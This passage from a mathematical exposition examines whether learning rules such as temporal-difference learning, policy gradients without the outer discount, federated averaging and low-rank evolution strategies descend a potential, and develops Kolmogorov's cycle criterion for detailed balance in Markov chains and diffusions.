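Temporal-difference learning, or TD, estimates how much reward will follow each situation in which an agent may find itself. (The usual word is "state", but here that means the learner's own numbers.) In the simplest version, TD(0), the agent keeps one estimate $v_i$ for each situation $i$. When it moves from $i$ to $j$ and receives a reward $\rho$, it changes $v_i$ in proportion to

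$$\rho+\gamma v_j-v_i,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma<1$ makes later rewards count for less. This looks like gradient descent on the squared gap between $v_i$ and the target $\rho+\gamma v_j$. But the target contains another estimate, and the rule treats it as a constant. True gradient descent on the squared gap would change $v_j$ as well.

Let $m_{ij}$ be the long-run share of steps that go from $i$ to $j$. The expected update of $v_i$ is $\sum_j m_{ij}(\rho_{ij}+\gamma v_j-v_i)$, so

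$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial v_j}=\gamma m_{ij},\qquad \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial v_i}=\gamma m_{ji}.$$

TD(0) with a table of estimates is therefore a gradient field only if the agent moves from $i$ to $j$ as often as from $j$ to $i$, for every pair of states. This is detailed balance, applied to the environment rather than the learner. If the agent always goes from A to B to C and back to A, one cross-derivative in each pair is $\gamma/3$ and the other is 0. Two of the eigenvalues, $-(2+\gamma)/6\pm i\gamma\sqrt3/6$, are then complex, so the estimates spiral towards their correct values, although their squared distance from those values still falls throughout.

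Realistic problems have too many situations to list in a table, so the learner computes its estimates from features. With the linear estimate $v=\theta\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are the features of the current and next situations, the cross-derivatives for $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ differ by $\gamma\,\mathbb E[\phi_i\phi'_j-\phi_j\phi'_i]$. Etienne Barnard showed in 1993 that TD learning is not gradient descent on any function.

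*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020) restates the known result that TD(0) with linear features still converges to a unique point under standard assumptions, provided that the data come from the policy being evaluated. The error at that point is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest error the features allow, and the multiple depends on the discount factor. With nonlinear estimates, TD can diverge.

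An algorithm can also diverge when its update field has a potential. In a standard example, a single parameter $\theta$ gives the estimates $\theta$ and $2\theta$ for two situations, and the learner sees only unrewarded steps from the first to the second. The update is $2\gamma\theta-\theta=(2\gamma-1)\theta$, so $\theta$ diverges for $\gamma>\tfrac12$. Because there is only one variable, the field has a potential, $-(2\gamma-1)\theta^2/2$, which is unbounded below for these values of $\gamma$.

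### Policy gradients without the outer discount

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Policy-gradient methods adjust its parameters $\theta$ directly to increase the expected discounted return, the sum of all rewards with the reward at time $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The gradient of this quantity is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\psi_t\,Q_t\Big].$$

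Here $\psi_t$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken at time $t$, and $Q_t$ is the expected reward from then on, discounted back to time $t$. Most programs leave out the factor $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this factor would give the action at step 500 less than 1% of the weight of the first action. Nota and Thomas checked the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, and all eight omit the factor. Only one of the eight accompanying papers mentions the omission.

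Their counterexample has two decisions. In the first, the agent either goes on to the second or ends the episode without a reward. In the second, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and the episode ends. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of going on and of taking the reward, each a logistic function of its own parameter, so that $p_i$ has the slope $s_i=p_i(1-p_i)$. The discounted return is $\gamma p_1p_2$, because the reward arrives one step late. Its gradient is $(\gamma s_1p_2,\ \gamma p_1s_2)$. Dropping the outer discount removes $\gamma$ from the second component:

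$$F=(\gamma s_1p_2,\ p_1s_2),\qquad \frac{\partial F_1}{\partial\theta_2}=\gamma s_1s_2,\qquad \frac{\partial F_2}{\partial\theta_1}=s_1s_2.$$

The cross-derivatives differ at every state unless $\gamma=1$. With both probabilities at one half, they are $\gamma/16$ and $1/16$.

The general reason is that $F$ is a weighted sum of the gradients of the values of all situations, with weights that depend on how often the agent visits each situation. Those frequencies depend on the policy, so differentiating $F$ produces products of the gradient of a frequency and the gradient of a value, which need not be symmetric.

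In this example the asymmetry does no harm. Both probabilities rise, as they should, and rescaling the second parameter to $\sqrt\gamma\,\theta_2$ makes the Jacobian symmetric for any $\gamma>0$. Similarly, whenever each situation has its own parameters, the omission multiplies each situation's part of the true gradient by a positive number, the expected number of visits divided by the discounted number. Small updates therefore never lower the discounted return.

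Serious harm requires parameters that several situations share. In the task that Nota and Thomas use to show this, a single parameter sets the probability $p$ of choosing action 1 everywhere, and $\gamma=0$. The first choice gives $+1$ for action 1 and $-1$ for action 2. At the second, action 1 gives $-2$ and leads to a reward of 100, while action 2 gives $+2$ and leads to $-100$. Always choosing action 1 is best for both the immediate reward at the start and the total. With $\gamma=0$, the true gradient would count only the first choice and raise $p$. The update without the outer discount also counts the immediate reward of the second choice:

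$$2p(1-p)-4p(1-p)=-2p(1-p).$$

This is negative for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, so exact updates drive $p$ towards 0. The immediate return tends to $-1$ and the total to $-99$, the lowest values any policy can have. Nota and Thomas report that similar tasks exist for discount factors of 0.99 and above if episodes are long enough. Shared parameters are also normal in practice, since every neural network has them.

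But the update in this task is a gradient, because there is only one parameter and $-2p(1-p)$ is the slope of $-2p$ with respect to it. So the two results are independent. The agent learns well in the first task even though its update has no potential, and in the second it climbs $-2p$ to the worst policy.

The theorem covers the expected update summed over whole episodes, with exact values of $Q_t$ and data from the current policy, so it doesn't settle what complete algorithms do. PPO, for example, collects a batch of data and then improves a surrogate objective on that batch. With the batch and its value estimates held fixed, the surrogate has a gradient. There may be no single objective across batches, however, as the policy changes the data. Nota and Thomas call it an open question why methods without the outer discount work well in many applications.

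### Federated averaging

In federated averaging, a server sends a model $x$ to several clients, such as phones, that keep their data private. Each client takes $k$ steps of gradient descent on its own loss and returns the result, and the server averages the results to get the next model. With $k=1$, this is gradient descent on the average loss. In practice $k$ is larger, to reduce communication. *Iterated Vector Fields and Conservatism, with Applications to Federated Learning* (Charles and Rush, 2021) studies whether the server's update is still a gradient when $k>1$.

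Consider one client with loss $f$, step size $h$ and $k=2$. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ at the starting point and $H'$ the same matrix after the first step. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the two steps together is $(I-hH')(I-hH)$. Each factor is symmetric, but transposing the product reverses their order, so the Jacobian and its transpose differ by

$$h^2(H'H-HH').$$

This is zero only if the two matrices commute. For small steps the asymmetry is of order $h^3$, because $H'$ differs from $H$ by an amount proportional to $h$. For example, with $f=x^2y$, a cubic that Charles and Rush also use, the cross-derivatives of the two-step update at $(1,1)$ with $h=0.1$ are $-0.324$ and $-0.328$.

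The same formula explains the cases in which a surrogate loss exists. If $f$ is quadratic, $H$ is constant and so commutes with itself. If $f$ is a sum of functions of one variable each, all the matrices are diagonal and so commute. Charles and Rush prove that a surrogate also exists for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, when the data points are at right angles to each other, because the matrices then share their eigenvectors. Without right angles, a surrogate may not exist even for a convex loss. For example, $e^x + e^{x+y}$ has no surrogate, although each term has one.

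If each client's total update over its local steps is a gradient, so is the average update, and the server performs exact gradient descent on a surrogate loss. This surrogate may differ from the intended loss. Suppose two clients have losses $\tfrac12x^2$ and $\tfrac92(x-1)^2$, whose average is lowest at $x=0.9$. With step size $h=0.1$ and $k=10$ local steps, the surrogate is lowest at about 0.61. As $k$ grows, its minimum approaches 0.5, halfway between the clients' optima, because many local steps remove the extra influence of the second client's steeper loss.

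Even without a surrogate, the server is guaranteed to converge when the losses are strongly convex, according to a result by Malinovskiy and colleagues that Charles and Rush cite. With non-convex losses, it may never converge. In Charles and Rush's example, each of two clients has a loss that has two bowl-shaped valleys and is flat everywhere else. The first client's valleys are lowest at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and stretch far in the $y$-direction. The second's are lowest at $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ and stretch far in the $x$-direction. Each client runs until it stops moving. From $(0,1)$, only the second client is in a valley and moves to $(-1,1)$, so the server's average is $(-\tfrac12,1)$. There both clients are in valleys, and their results average to $(-1,0)$. The pattern repeats on each side of the square, and after eight rounds the model is back at $(0,1)$. (The published calculation omits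 a factor of one half when only one client moves, which places some of the stops at the corners, but the period is eight either way.) No function can fall on every round of such a loop, including the average of the two losses, even though each client lowers its own loss whenever it moves.

### Synapses that change in the wrong direction

In the brain, some synapses grow stronger when the two neurons they connect are active together, which is called Hebbian plasticity. Others grow weaker, which is anti-Hebbian. Ninou and colleagues model this diversity by starting from gradient descent and flipping the sign of the update for some weights. Consider the weights $w_j$ from hidden neurons with activities $h_j$ to a single output, and let $d_j$ be $+1$ for a normal weight and $-1$ for a flipped one. For a squared error averaged over inputs,

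$$\frac{\partial\dot w_j}{\partial w_l}=-d_j\langle h_jh_l\rangle,\qquad \frac{\partial\dot w_l}{\partial w_j}=-d_l\langle h_jh_l\rangle,$$

so the cross-derivatives are opposite whenever one weight is flipped, the other isn't and the two activities are correlated. Ninou and colleagues find non-gradient terms in Hebbian networks with excitatory and inhibitory neurons too, unless the inhibitory neurons receive no input from outside.

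Their smallest network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and it should learn to multiply by $s>0$. With the second update flipped,

$$\dot w_1=w_2(s-w_1w_2),\qquad \dot w_2=-w_1(s-w_1w_2).$$

The first weight descends the squared error and the second climbs it, so this is a game between two learners with opposite losses. The cross-derivatives are $s-2w_1w_2$ and its negative. Multiplying the first equation by $w_1$ and the second by $w_2$ and adding shows that $w_1^2+w_2^2$ is constant, so the weights move on a circle about the origin. If $w_1^2+w_2^2$ is less than $2s$, the circle never reaches the solutions $w_1w_2=s$, and the weights go round forever. The paper puts this boundary at $s$, but the smallest circle that touches the solutions does so at $w_1=w_2=\sqrt s$, where $w_1^2+w_2^2=2s$. On larger circles, the half of the solutions with $|w_2|>|w_1|$ are stable.

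This rotation can also help. From $(1.5,-1.5)$ with $s=1$, plain gradient descent moves straight to the origin, a saddle of the loss, and stops there without learning anything. The flipped rule carries the weights round the circle to a point where $w_1w_2=1$.

In larger networks, the outcome depends on which layer contains the flipped weights and on the network's shape. Ninou and colleagues calculated when the zero-error solutions of wide linear networks become unstable, and simulated networks with 220 neurons:

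- *Flipped weights into the hidden layer.* The solutions lose stability once the number of inputs exceeds about 0.3 times the number of hidden neurons, almost regardless of how many weights are flipped. The weights then change chaotically and performance collapses.
- *Flipped weights into the output.* The solutions can remain stable with up to half of these weights flipped, depending on the network's shape. Beyond the threshold the error spikes, but the network usually finds other weights with low error.

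The gain in speed also appeared in nonlinear networks with 100 inputs and 10 hidden neurons. Flipping just one of the 1,010 weights made learning faster, and a smaller advantage remained until half of the output weights were flipped. The advantage disappeared when the target function was too complex, where both rules did badly. These networks are all small and learn from random inputs, and Ninou and colleagues say tests on realistic tasks are still needed.

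### Backward passes that do not match the forward pass

Training a neural network alternates between a forward pass, which computes the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the derivatives for the update. Sometimes the backward pass uses different weights on purpose. In *feedback alignment*, a proposal for how brains might learn, fixed random weights carry the error backwards in place of the network's own. In the two-weight network, with a fixed backward weight $b$, the rule is

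$$\dot w_1=b(s-w_1w_2),\qquad \dot w_2=w_1(s-w_1w_2),$$

and the cross-derivatives are $-bw_1$ and $s-2w_1w_2$. They agree only on a curve in the plane, so there is no potential. The error $s-w_1w_2$ nevertheless shrinks as long as $bw_2+w_1^2$ is positive, which holds whenever the forward and backward weights have the same sign. The rule also favours this agreement, because $w_2-w_1^2/(2b)$ stays constant. As $w_1$ grows in size, $w_2$ shifts towards the sign of $b$. Ninou and colleagues note that other researchers have seen such partial alignment in simulations.

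The gradient can also fail to match the loss by accident. *Same Loss, Different Gradients* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined image classifiers whose loss contains a Bessel function, which takes a lot of computation to evaluate. One program approximated the function in the forward pass, then used a separate rule to approximate its derivative in the backward pass and capped the result. The derivative it supplied was therefore not the derivative of the loss it computed.

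With a single quantity $r$ this would not matter, since any continuous function of $r$ is the derivative of something. The potential disappears when the program combines several classes. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the forward pass gives class $j$, $v_j$ the true gradient of that class's score and $w_j$ the gradient that the backward pass supplies. The update is a sum of the $w_j$ with weights that depend on the $p_j$. Differentiating those weights brings in the $v_j$, and what remains after the symmetric terms cancel is

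$$J-J^{\mathsf T}=\bar v\bar w^{\mathsf T}-\bar w\bar v^{\mathsf T},$$

up to the sign convention of the update, where the bars denote averages over classes with weights $p_j$. This is zero only if the average true gradient and the average supplied gradient point along the same line.

Peng and colleagues compared the original program with a version that differentiates its own forward pass correctly. From the same starting state, the two programs computed bit-identical losses but different gradients, and their parameters drifted apart over 1,000 updates. This drift is weak evidence of rotation, because any small change to the gradients can separate two training runs. The correct gradients changed accuracy only slightly, raising it by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points on three versions of CIFAR-10 and lowering it by 0.3 to 0.4 points on two versions of CIFAR-100.

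### Low-rank evolution strategies

*Evolution strategies* train a network without any backward pass. They add random perturbations $E$ to the weights $W$, measure how well each perturbed network performs, and move $W$ towards the perturbations that did well. If $f$ is the performance and $\sigma$ the size of the perturbations, the expected update is

$$g(W)=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb E\big[E\,f(W+\sigma E)\big].$$

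If the entries of $E$ are independent normal random numbers, integration by parts shows that $g$ is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of $f$, namely $f$ averaged over the perturbed weights. Storing a full random matrix for every perturbation is slow for large models, so a method called EGGROLL uses low-rank matrices, often the product of one random column and one random row. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) worked out how this affects the expected update in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*.

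They break $f$ into waves of the form $\cos\langle T,W\rangle$, where $\langle T,W\rangle$ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries and the matrix $T$ gives the direction in which the wave varies. The gradient of such a wave points along $T$, and smoothing only shrinks it. With rank $r$, the expected update instead points along

$$\Big(I+\frac{\sigma^2}{r}TT^{\mathsf T}\Big)^{-1}T,$$

which is generally a different direction. For the wave $\cos(W_{11}+2W_{22})$ on $2\times2$ matrices with $r=\sigma=1$, the cross-derivatives of the updates to $W_{11}$ and $W_{22}$ are about $-0.32$ and $-0.13$ at the origin. More generally, Kaya and Hashemi prove that the update is a gradient for every $f$ and every $\sigma$ only if the perturbations are equally likely to point in all directions. Low-rank perturbations never are.

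They also construct a sum of waves that has a strict maximum at the origin, and show that the rank-one update moves away from this maximum along one direction. With rank two, the same maximum attracts. The example works only when the perturbations are large compared with the waves. On quadratic functions, the expected update is exactly the gradient at every rank. For smooth functions, the extra error due to low rank is proportional to $\sigma^2/r$ when $\sigma$ is small.

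Sampling noise also makes any rotation hard to detect. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the variance of the estimated gradient is about 17 million times the gradient's squared length, divided by the number of perturbations. Using rank-one perturbations instead of full random matrices increases this variance by only 0.098%. The method trains language models well even at rank one, so the lack of a potential doesn't seem to have been a practical obstacle, but this doesn't show how large the rotation is.

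### Physical learners with nonreciprocal response

Some researchers build materials and circuits that learn through their own physical response. In the model of Niu, Bi and van Wyk (2026), in *Reciprocity Separates Gradient Flow from Rotation in Conservative Physical Learning*, a layered network routes a fixed amount of flow from inputs to outputs, and learning changes how each node divides what it receives. ("Conservative" in the title refers to the conserved flow.) A controller at the outputs turns the error $e$, the target minus the output, into a signal that changes the network. Together they produce

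$$\dot e=-Re,$$

where the matrix $R$ describes how an error in one output changes the others. If $R$ is symmetric, the response is *reciprocal*. Niu and colleagues prove that for a class of controllers with this property, the parameters follow the downhill slope of the squared error multiplied by a positive semidefinite matrix, so learning is steepest descent with changed distances.

A conserved total does not guarantee that dynamics descend a potential. In the standard model of a population that plays rock-paper-scissors, the shares of the three strategies always add up to one, but they cycle forever.

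To produce rotation, the controller needs at least three outputs when it learns from one example. The outputs have a fixed sum, so two of them leave the error only a line to move on, while three leave a plane. In that plane, Niu and colleagues choose a controller that gives

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha&-\Omega\\ \Omega&\alpha\end{pmatrix}.$$

The cross-derivatives of $\dot e$ are then $\Omega$ and $-\Omega$. These are the same dynamics as the spiral, with $\Omega$ in place of $w$, and the squared error falls at a rate that depends only on $\alpha$.

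Rotation affects learning once the steps have a finite size. For the plain spiral, a step of size $h$ multiplies $r^2$ by $(1-h)^2+h^2w^2$, so rotation always leaves the state farther from the origin than the same step without it, and if $h$ exceeds $2/(1+w^2)$ the state moves away from the origin. In the flow network, the outputs depend nonlinearly on the parameters, and the resulting curvature can outweigh this effect. Averaged over the two directions of rotation, rotation changes the loss after one step by about $h^2\Omega^2Q$, where $Q$ can be positive or negative depending on the local curvature. In simulations, the predicted sign was correct for new families of networks, but a single-step advantage could vanish over a longer run because the rotating learner visited different states.

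## Detailed balance and Kolmogorov's cycle criterion

The learning algorithms above have formulas we can differentiate. Many other systems move among a finite number of states, and we only see how often each move occurs. We can't compute a Jacobian for these systems, but we can multiply the probabilities of the moves around a loop and compare the result with the product for the same loop in reverse. Andrey Kolmogorov showed that the moves fit a potential exactly when the two products are equal for every loop.

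### Transition probabilities and detailed balance

A *Markov chain* moves among a list of states one step at a time, and the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a chain in state $i$ will be in state $j$ one step later. For each $i$ these probabilities add up to 1, including $P_{ii}$, the probability of staying put. Assume that there are finitely many states and that the chain can get from any state to any other, perhaps in several steps. It then has exactly one stationary distribution, which gives every state $i$ a positive weight $\pi_i$ and satisfies

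$$\pi_j=\sum_i\pi_iP_{ij}.$$

The product $\pi_iP_{ij}$ is the long-run share of steps that go from $i$ to $j$. *Detailed balance* means that this share equals the share of steps from $j$ to $i$, for every pair of states:

$$\pi_iP_{ij}=\pi_jP_{ji}.$$

Summing both sides over $i$ gives the previous equation, so weights that satisfy detailed balance are always stationary. The converse is false, because stationarity only requires the total flow into each state to equal the total flow out, and a steady net flow around a cycle also meets that condition.

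If a stationary chain has detailed balance, a film of it looks the same backwards. For three successive states $a$, $b$ and $c$,

$$\pi_aP_{ab}P_{bc}=P_{ba}\,\pi_bP_{bc}=P_{ba}P_{cb}\,\pi_c,$$

so the sequence $a,b,c$ is exactly as frequent as $c,b,a$. The course note *Lecture-22* extends this to sequences of any length. Mathematicians therefore call such a chain *reversible*. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger analysed the time reversal of random motion in 1931, and Chetrite, Muratore-Ginanneschi and Schwieger (2021), in *E. Schrödinger's 1931 paper "On the Reversal of the Laws of Nature"*, describe his paper as a prominent inspiration for Kolmogorov's work on the subject.

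### Two chains with three states

Consider a chain with these probabilities, which we can call the *sloped chain*:

$$\begin{aligned}P_{12}&=0.25,&P_{23}&=0.25,&P_{13}&=0.125,\\ P_{21}&=0.5,&P_{32}&=0.5,&P_{31}&=0.5.\end{aligned}$$

The chain stays in its current state with the remaining probability. Stationary weights in the ratio 4:2:1 satisfy detailed balance, since $4\times0.25=2\times0.5$, $2\times0.25=1\times0.5$ and $4\times0.125=1\times0.5$. The product of the transition probabilities around the loop $1\to2\to3\to1$ is $0.25\times0.25\times0.5=0.03125$. In the opposite direction it is $0.125\times0.5\times0.5$, which is also 0.03125.

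The *circling chain* has three states on a ring. It steps clockwise with probability 0.6, steps anticlockwise with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays put. The states are interchangeable, so each has a stationary weight of one third. Between any two neighbours, 20% of all steps go clockwise and 10% go anticlockwise, so detailed balance fails. The chain advances clockwise by 0.3 states per step on average and completes a net lap about every ten steps. The products of the transition probabilities round the loop are $0.6^3=0.216$ clockwise and $0.3^3=0.027$ anticlockwise. The logarithm of their ratio is the *cycle affinity*, which is $\ln8=3\ln2\approx2.08$ here and 0 for the sloped chain.

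We can't detect the circling from the stationary weights, because a chain that steps in each direction with probability 0.45 also spends a third of its time in each state. The order of the states matters, so the data have to include transitions.

### The criterion and its proof

*Kolmogorov's criterion* says that a chain of this kind satisfies detailed balance if and only if, for every closed path $i_0,i_1,\dots,i_n,i_0$,

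$$P_{i_0i_1}P_{i_1i_2}\cdots P_{i_ni_0}=P_{i_0i_n}P_{i_ni_{n-1}}\cdots P_{i_1i_0}.$$

Detailed balance implies Kolmogorov's criterion. If we multiply the detailed balance equations for all the moves around a cycle, each state's weight appears once on each side, so the weights cancel and leave the criterion.

Conversely, suppose the two products agree on every closed path. Then every possible move has a possible reverse. If the chain can move from $i$ to $j$, it can also return from $j$ to $i$ by some path. The forward product around this closed path is positive, so the backward product is positive too. Since $P_{ji}$ is one of its factors, $P_{ji} > 0$.

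We can now construct a potential. Give each move from $i$ to $j$ the height difference

$$V(j)-V(i)=-\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{P_{ji}},$$

so that a move which is more probable than its reverse goes downhill. Choose a starting state $a$, set $V(a)=0$, and let $V(x)$ be the sum of the height differences along some path from $a$ to $x$. As with zero circulation, the choice of path makes no difference, because two paths, one of them taken backwards, form a closed path. The sum round it is minus the logarithm of the forward product over the backward product, which by assumption is $-\ln1=0$.

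Rearranging the height difference gives

$$e^{-V(i)}P_{ij}=e^{-V(j)}P_{ji}.$$

The weights $e^{-V(i)}$, divided by their total, therefore satisfy detailed balance, which completes the proof. In *The Algebra of Reversible Markov Chains*, Pistone and Rogantin (2010) give essentially this argument without logarithms by showing that the ratio of the two products along a path depends only on where the path ends.

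For the sloped chain, the formula places state 2 higher than state 1 by $\ln2$, and state 3 higher than state 2 by $\ln2$. The direct move from 1 to 3 gives a height difference of $-\ln(0.125/0.5)=2\ln2$, which agrees. The weights $e^{-V}$ are in the ratio 4:2:1. In the circling chain, every clockwise step goes down by $\ln2$, so after one lap state 1 would have to lie $3\ln2$ below itself. The polar angle failed as a potential for the earlier field $G$ for the same reason.

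*Lecture-22* proves the second direction differently, by summing the criterion over all paths of a given length between two states and letting the length go to infinity. This proof is shorter, but it doesn't construct the potential, and it assumes that the distribution of the chain's state eventually stops depending on where the chain started. That assumption fails for a chain that alternates between two states, even though such a chain satisfies detailed balance.

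The stationary weights don't appear in Kolmogorov's criterion, so we can estimate each $P_{ij}$ from short runs that start in whatever state we choose, which suits agents built on language models. We can also use raw transition counts instead of probabilities, because converting them would divide the products for both directions of a loop by the same numbers of visits. Comparing the counts from $i$ to $j$ with those from $j$ to $i$ is a riskier way to check detailed balance, because it only works once the chain has settled. If we start the sloped chain many times in state 3 and record one step, we see many moves out of state 3 and none into it.

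### What the potential leaves open

A chain with a potential can still move uphill. The sloped chain leaves state 1, its lowest, on 37.5% of the steps that start there. The potential only determines how probable a move is relative to its reverse. Pistone and Rogantin show that a reversible chain's moves between different states have the form

$$P_{ij}=s_{ij}\sqrt{\pi_j/\pi_i}=s_{ij}\,e^{-(V(j)-V(i))/2},$$

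where $s_{ij}=s_{ji}$ can be any positive number that keeps the total probability of leaving a state at or below 1. This number describes how easy it is to pass between the two states in either direction, and the potential has no influence on it. From state 3, the sloped chain moves to states 1 and 2 equally often, although state 1 is lower. The drop to state 2 is smaller, but the passage to it is easier ($s_{23}\approx0.35$, against $s_{13}=0.25$).

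Even perfect knowledge of $V$ doesn't tell us where the chain is likely to go next. If we interpret $V$ as an agent's preferences, we should expect the agent to end up in low-$V$ states more often than in high-$V$ ones, but we shouldn't expect it to choose the best available move at each step.

### How many cycles need checking

The number of cycles grows very quickly with the number of states. If ten states are all connected to each other, there are 556,014 different cycles, not counting direction. Fortunately, 36 of them are enough. By a classical result of graph theory, a connected network with $N$ states and $E$ edges has

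$$E-N+1$$

independent cycles, where an edge is a pair of states with transitions in both directions. The physicist Jürgen Schnakenberg brought such cycles into the study of random processes, using methods that Kirchhoff had developed for electric circuits.

A suitable set of cycles can be built from a *spanning tree*, a set of edges that connects all the states without forming a loop. The tree has $N-1$ edges, and the remaining $E-N+1$ edges are its *chords*. Andrieux and Gaspard explain in *Fluctuation theorem for currents and Schnakenberg network theory* that adding any one chord to the tree creates exactly one cycle. The cycles to check are the ones created this way, one for each chord.

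The proof above shows why these cycles suffice. A tree has only one route from the starting state to any other, so its edges determine $V$ everywhere without contradiction. Each chord adds a condition on the difference in $V$ between its ends, and checking the chord's cycle is the same as checking that condition. If every chord meets its condition, then every edge is consistent with $V$, and so every cycle satisfies Kolmogorov's criterion.

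When all the states are connected to each other, the formula gives $(N-1)(N-2)/2$ independent loops. Cruz de la Rosa and Guerrero-Poblete (2026) show in *Reducing Kolmogorov's Reversibility Criterion Via a Basis for the Interaction Graph Kernel* that checking triangles is enough. With four states, they check the triangles 123, 124 and 234. The loop 1, 3, 4, 1 needs no separate check, because its affinity equals the affinity of 124 plus that of 234 minus that of 123. The other edges appear once in each direction and cancel, as they did when we cut a surface into small cells.

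On a square grid of states, the small squares are a natural choice of cycles to check. A 3×3 grid has 9 states and 12 edges, so it has four independent cycles, one for each small square. Checking them is the discrete version of checking that the curl is zero. If we remove the middle state, 8 states and 8 edges remain. There are no small squares left, but the loop around the hole is still an independent cycle. This is why a field with a symmetric Jacobian can still have circulation around a missing point.

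The edges in the tree must be ones that the chain uses. In an example by Pistone and Rogantin, four states have the edges 12, 23, 34, 14 and 24, and checking the cycles 1241 and 12341 is normally enough. But if the chain never moves between states 1 and 2, each cycle's product is zero in both directions. Both cycles then pass, even if the chain circles steadily through 2, 3 and 4. Removing the unused edge leaves one independent cycle, the triangle 234.

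### Chains that always pass

A network without loops has $N-1$ edges and no cycles to check, so a chain on it always satisfies detailed balance, whatever its probabilities are. *Lecture-22* gives a direct reason. Removing one edge splits a tree into two parts, so the chain has to cross that edge to get from one part to the other. It can't cross twice in the same direction without coming back in between. The numbers of crossings in the two directions therefore never differ by more than one, and in the long run crossings in each direction are equally frequent.

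The test is informative only if the chain can go round a loop of three or more states. A two-state chain has no such loop, and neither does a *birth-death chain*, such as the length of a queue, which only goes up or down by one. These chains always pass, so passing gives no evidence of an objective, just as finding a potential for a field on a line gives none.

Whether there is a loop can depend on how much the observer records. Andrieux and Gaspard discuss a chemical system in which three different reactions create and destroy molecules of the same kind, each supplied by its own reservoir. The number of molecules $X$ only changes by one at a time, so an observer who records $X$ alone sees a birth-death chain, which passes. If the observer also records which reaction caused each change, two states have several edges between them, and going up by one reaction and down by another is a cycle.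 For going up by the third reaction and down by the first, the published rates give the affinity

$$\ln\frac{k_3[C]\,k_{-1}}{k_{-3}\,k_1[A]}.$$

Here $[A]$ and $[C]$ are the concentrations in the two reservoirs, and the $k$s are rate constants, with negative subscripts for the reactions that remove a molecule. The number $X$ cancels, so the affinity depends only on the reservoir concentrations and the rate constants. It is zero if the two reservoir concentrations are in equilibrium with each other.

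### Parts that pass and a whole that fails

A system can also fail Kolmogorov's criterion even if each of its parts would pass alone. *Cycle bases of reduced powers of graphs* (2016) uses independent cycles to show that three identical reversible automata form a reversible chain if they don't influence each other, and then raises the question of what happens when they do.

A game with two players and two options each is enough to show the difference. At each step, one randomly chosen player may switch. A satisfied player switches with probability 0.2, and a dissatisfied player with probability 0.8. If we hold one player's choice fixed, the other player's choice is a two-state chain and so has detailed balance. The four combinations of choices form a ring because only one player can switch at a time.

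If both players want to match, each step from a matching combination to a mismatched one has probability 0.1, and each step back has probability 0.4. The product of the probabilities round the ring is $0.1^2\times0.4^2$ in both directions, so there is a potential, and mismatched combinations lie $\ln4$ higher than matching ones. If one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, one of them is always dissatisfied, and that player's switch always moves the pair the same way round the ring. The product is then $0.4^4$ in that direction and $0.1^4$ in the other, so the affinity is $4\ln4\approx5.5$. As with the two learners who had losses $xy$ and $-xy$, the circulation comes from the conflict between the players.

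### Diffusions

The criterion has a counterpart for states that vary continuously. Let a state follow a vector field $F$ while independent random kicks push it with the same strength $D$ in every direction. Kolmogorov proved that a stationary *diffusion* of this kind is reversible exactly when $F$ is a gradient field. *Stochastic Geometric Mechanics in Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2022) restates the theorem in a more general form.

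We can see where it comes from by replacing space with a fine grid of spacing $h$. To reproduce the diffusion, let the state jump to the next grid point in the direction of $x_i$ at the rate $(D/h^2)\,e^{F_ih/2D}$, and back at the rate $(D/h^2)\,e^{-F_ih/2D}$. The criterion holds for rates just as it does for probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio of these two rates is $F_ih/D$, so adding up round a closed path $c$ gives, as $h$ shrinks,

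$$\text{cycle affinity}=\frac1D\oint F\cdot dc.$$

Kolmogorov's criterion has turned into the condition of zero circulation.

A second route also gives the stationary density $p$. The net flow of probability is

$$pF-D\nabla p,$$

where the first term is what the field carries along and the second is the spread from crowded regions to emptier ones. Stationarity means that this flow has no sources or sinks, while detailed balance means that it is zero everywhere. If it is zero, then $F=D\,\nabla\ln p$, which is the downhill slope of $U=-D\ln p$. Conversely, if $F=-\nabla U$, the density $p\propto e^{-U/D}$ makes the flow vanish. This requires $U$ to rise far enough away from the centre, since otherwise the state wanders off and no stationary distribution exists.

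With noise, the spiral has the stationary density $p\propto e^{-r^2/2D}$ for every value of $w$, because the flow $w\,p\,(-y,x)$ runs along circles on which $p$ is constant and so never changes $p$. Even a large collection of snapshots would look the same as if the system were descending $r^2/2$ with noise, just as snapshots of the circling chain look like those of a chain with no net circulation. The rotation does show up in the affinity of the circle with radius $R$, which is $2\pi wR^2/D$ and is zero only when $w=0$.

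### Uneven noise

The condition that the noise be equal in all directions matters because unequal noise changes which quantity must be a gradient. If the noise strengths $D_i$ differ between variables but not between states, a reversible diffusion has to satisfy $F_i=D_i\,\partial\ln p/\partial x_i$, so $F_i/D_i$ has to be a gradient. For example, the field $(-x-\tfrac12y,\ -y-\tfrac12x)$ has a potential, but if the noise has strength $D$ in $x$ and $2D$ in $y$, the cross-derivatives of $F_i/D_i$ are $-1/(2D)$ and $-1/(4D)$. These are unequal, so probability circulates. A learner that descends a single loss can therefore fail the cycle test because its noise is unequal across directions.

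Detailed balance, by contrast, doesn't depend on the choice of units. When we recorded $Y=2y$ instead of $y$, this field became $(-x-\tfrac14Y,\ -Y-x)$ and stopped being a gradient. But if $x$ and $y$ both receive noise of strength $D$, the noise in $Y$ has strength $4D$. Dividing each component by its noise strength makes the cross-derivatives equal again, at $-1/(4D)$.

Here the noise serves as the metric in $F=-M^{-1}\nabla V$. The theorem of Bárta, Chill and Fašangová was uninformative because one could choose the metric to fit the motion. But an observer can measure the strength of the noise separately, from how widely repeated runs scatter over a short time, so the claim of steepest descent in this metric could turn out to be false.

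If the noise also varies from state to state, the condition becomes
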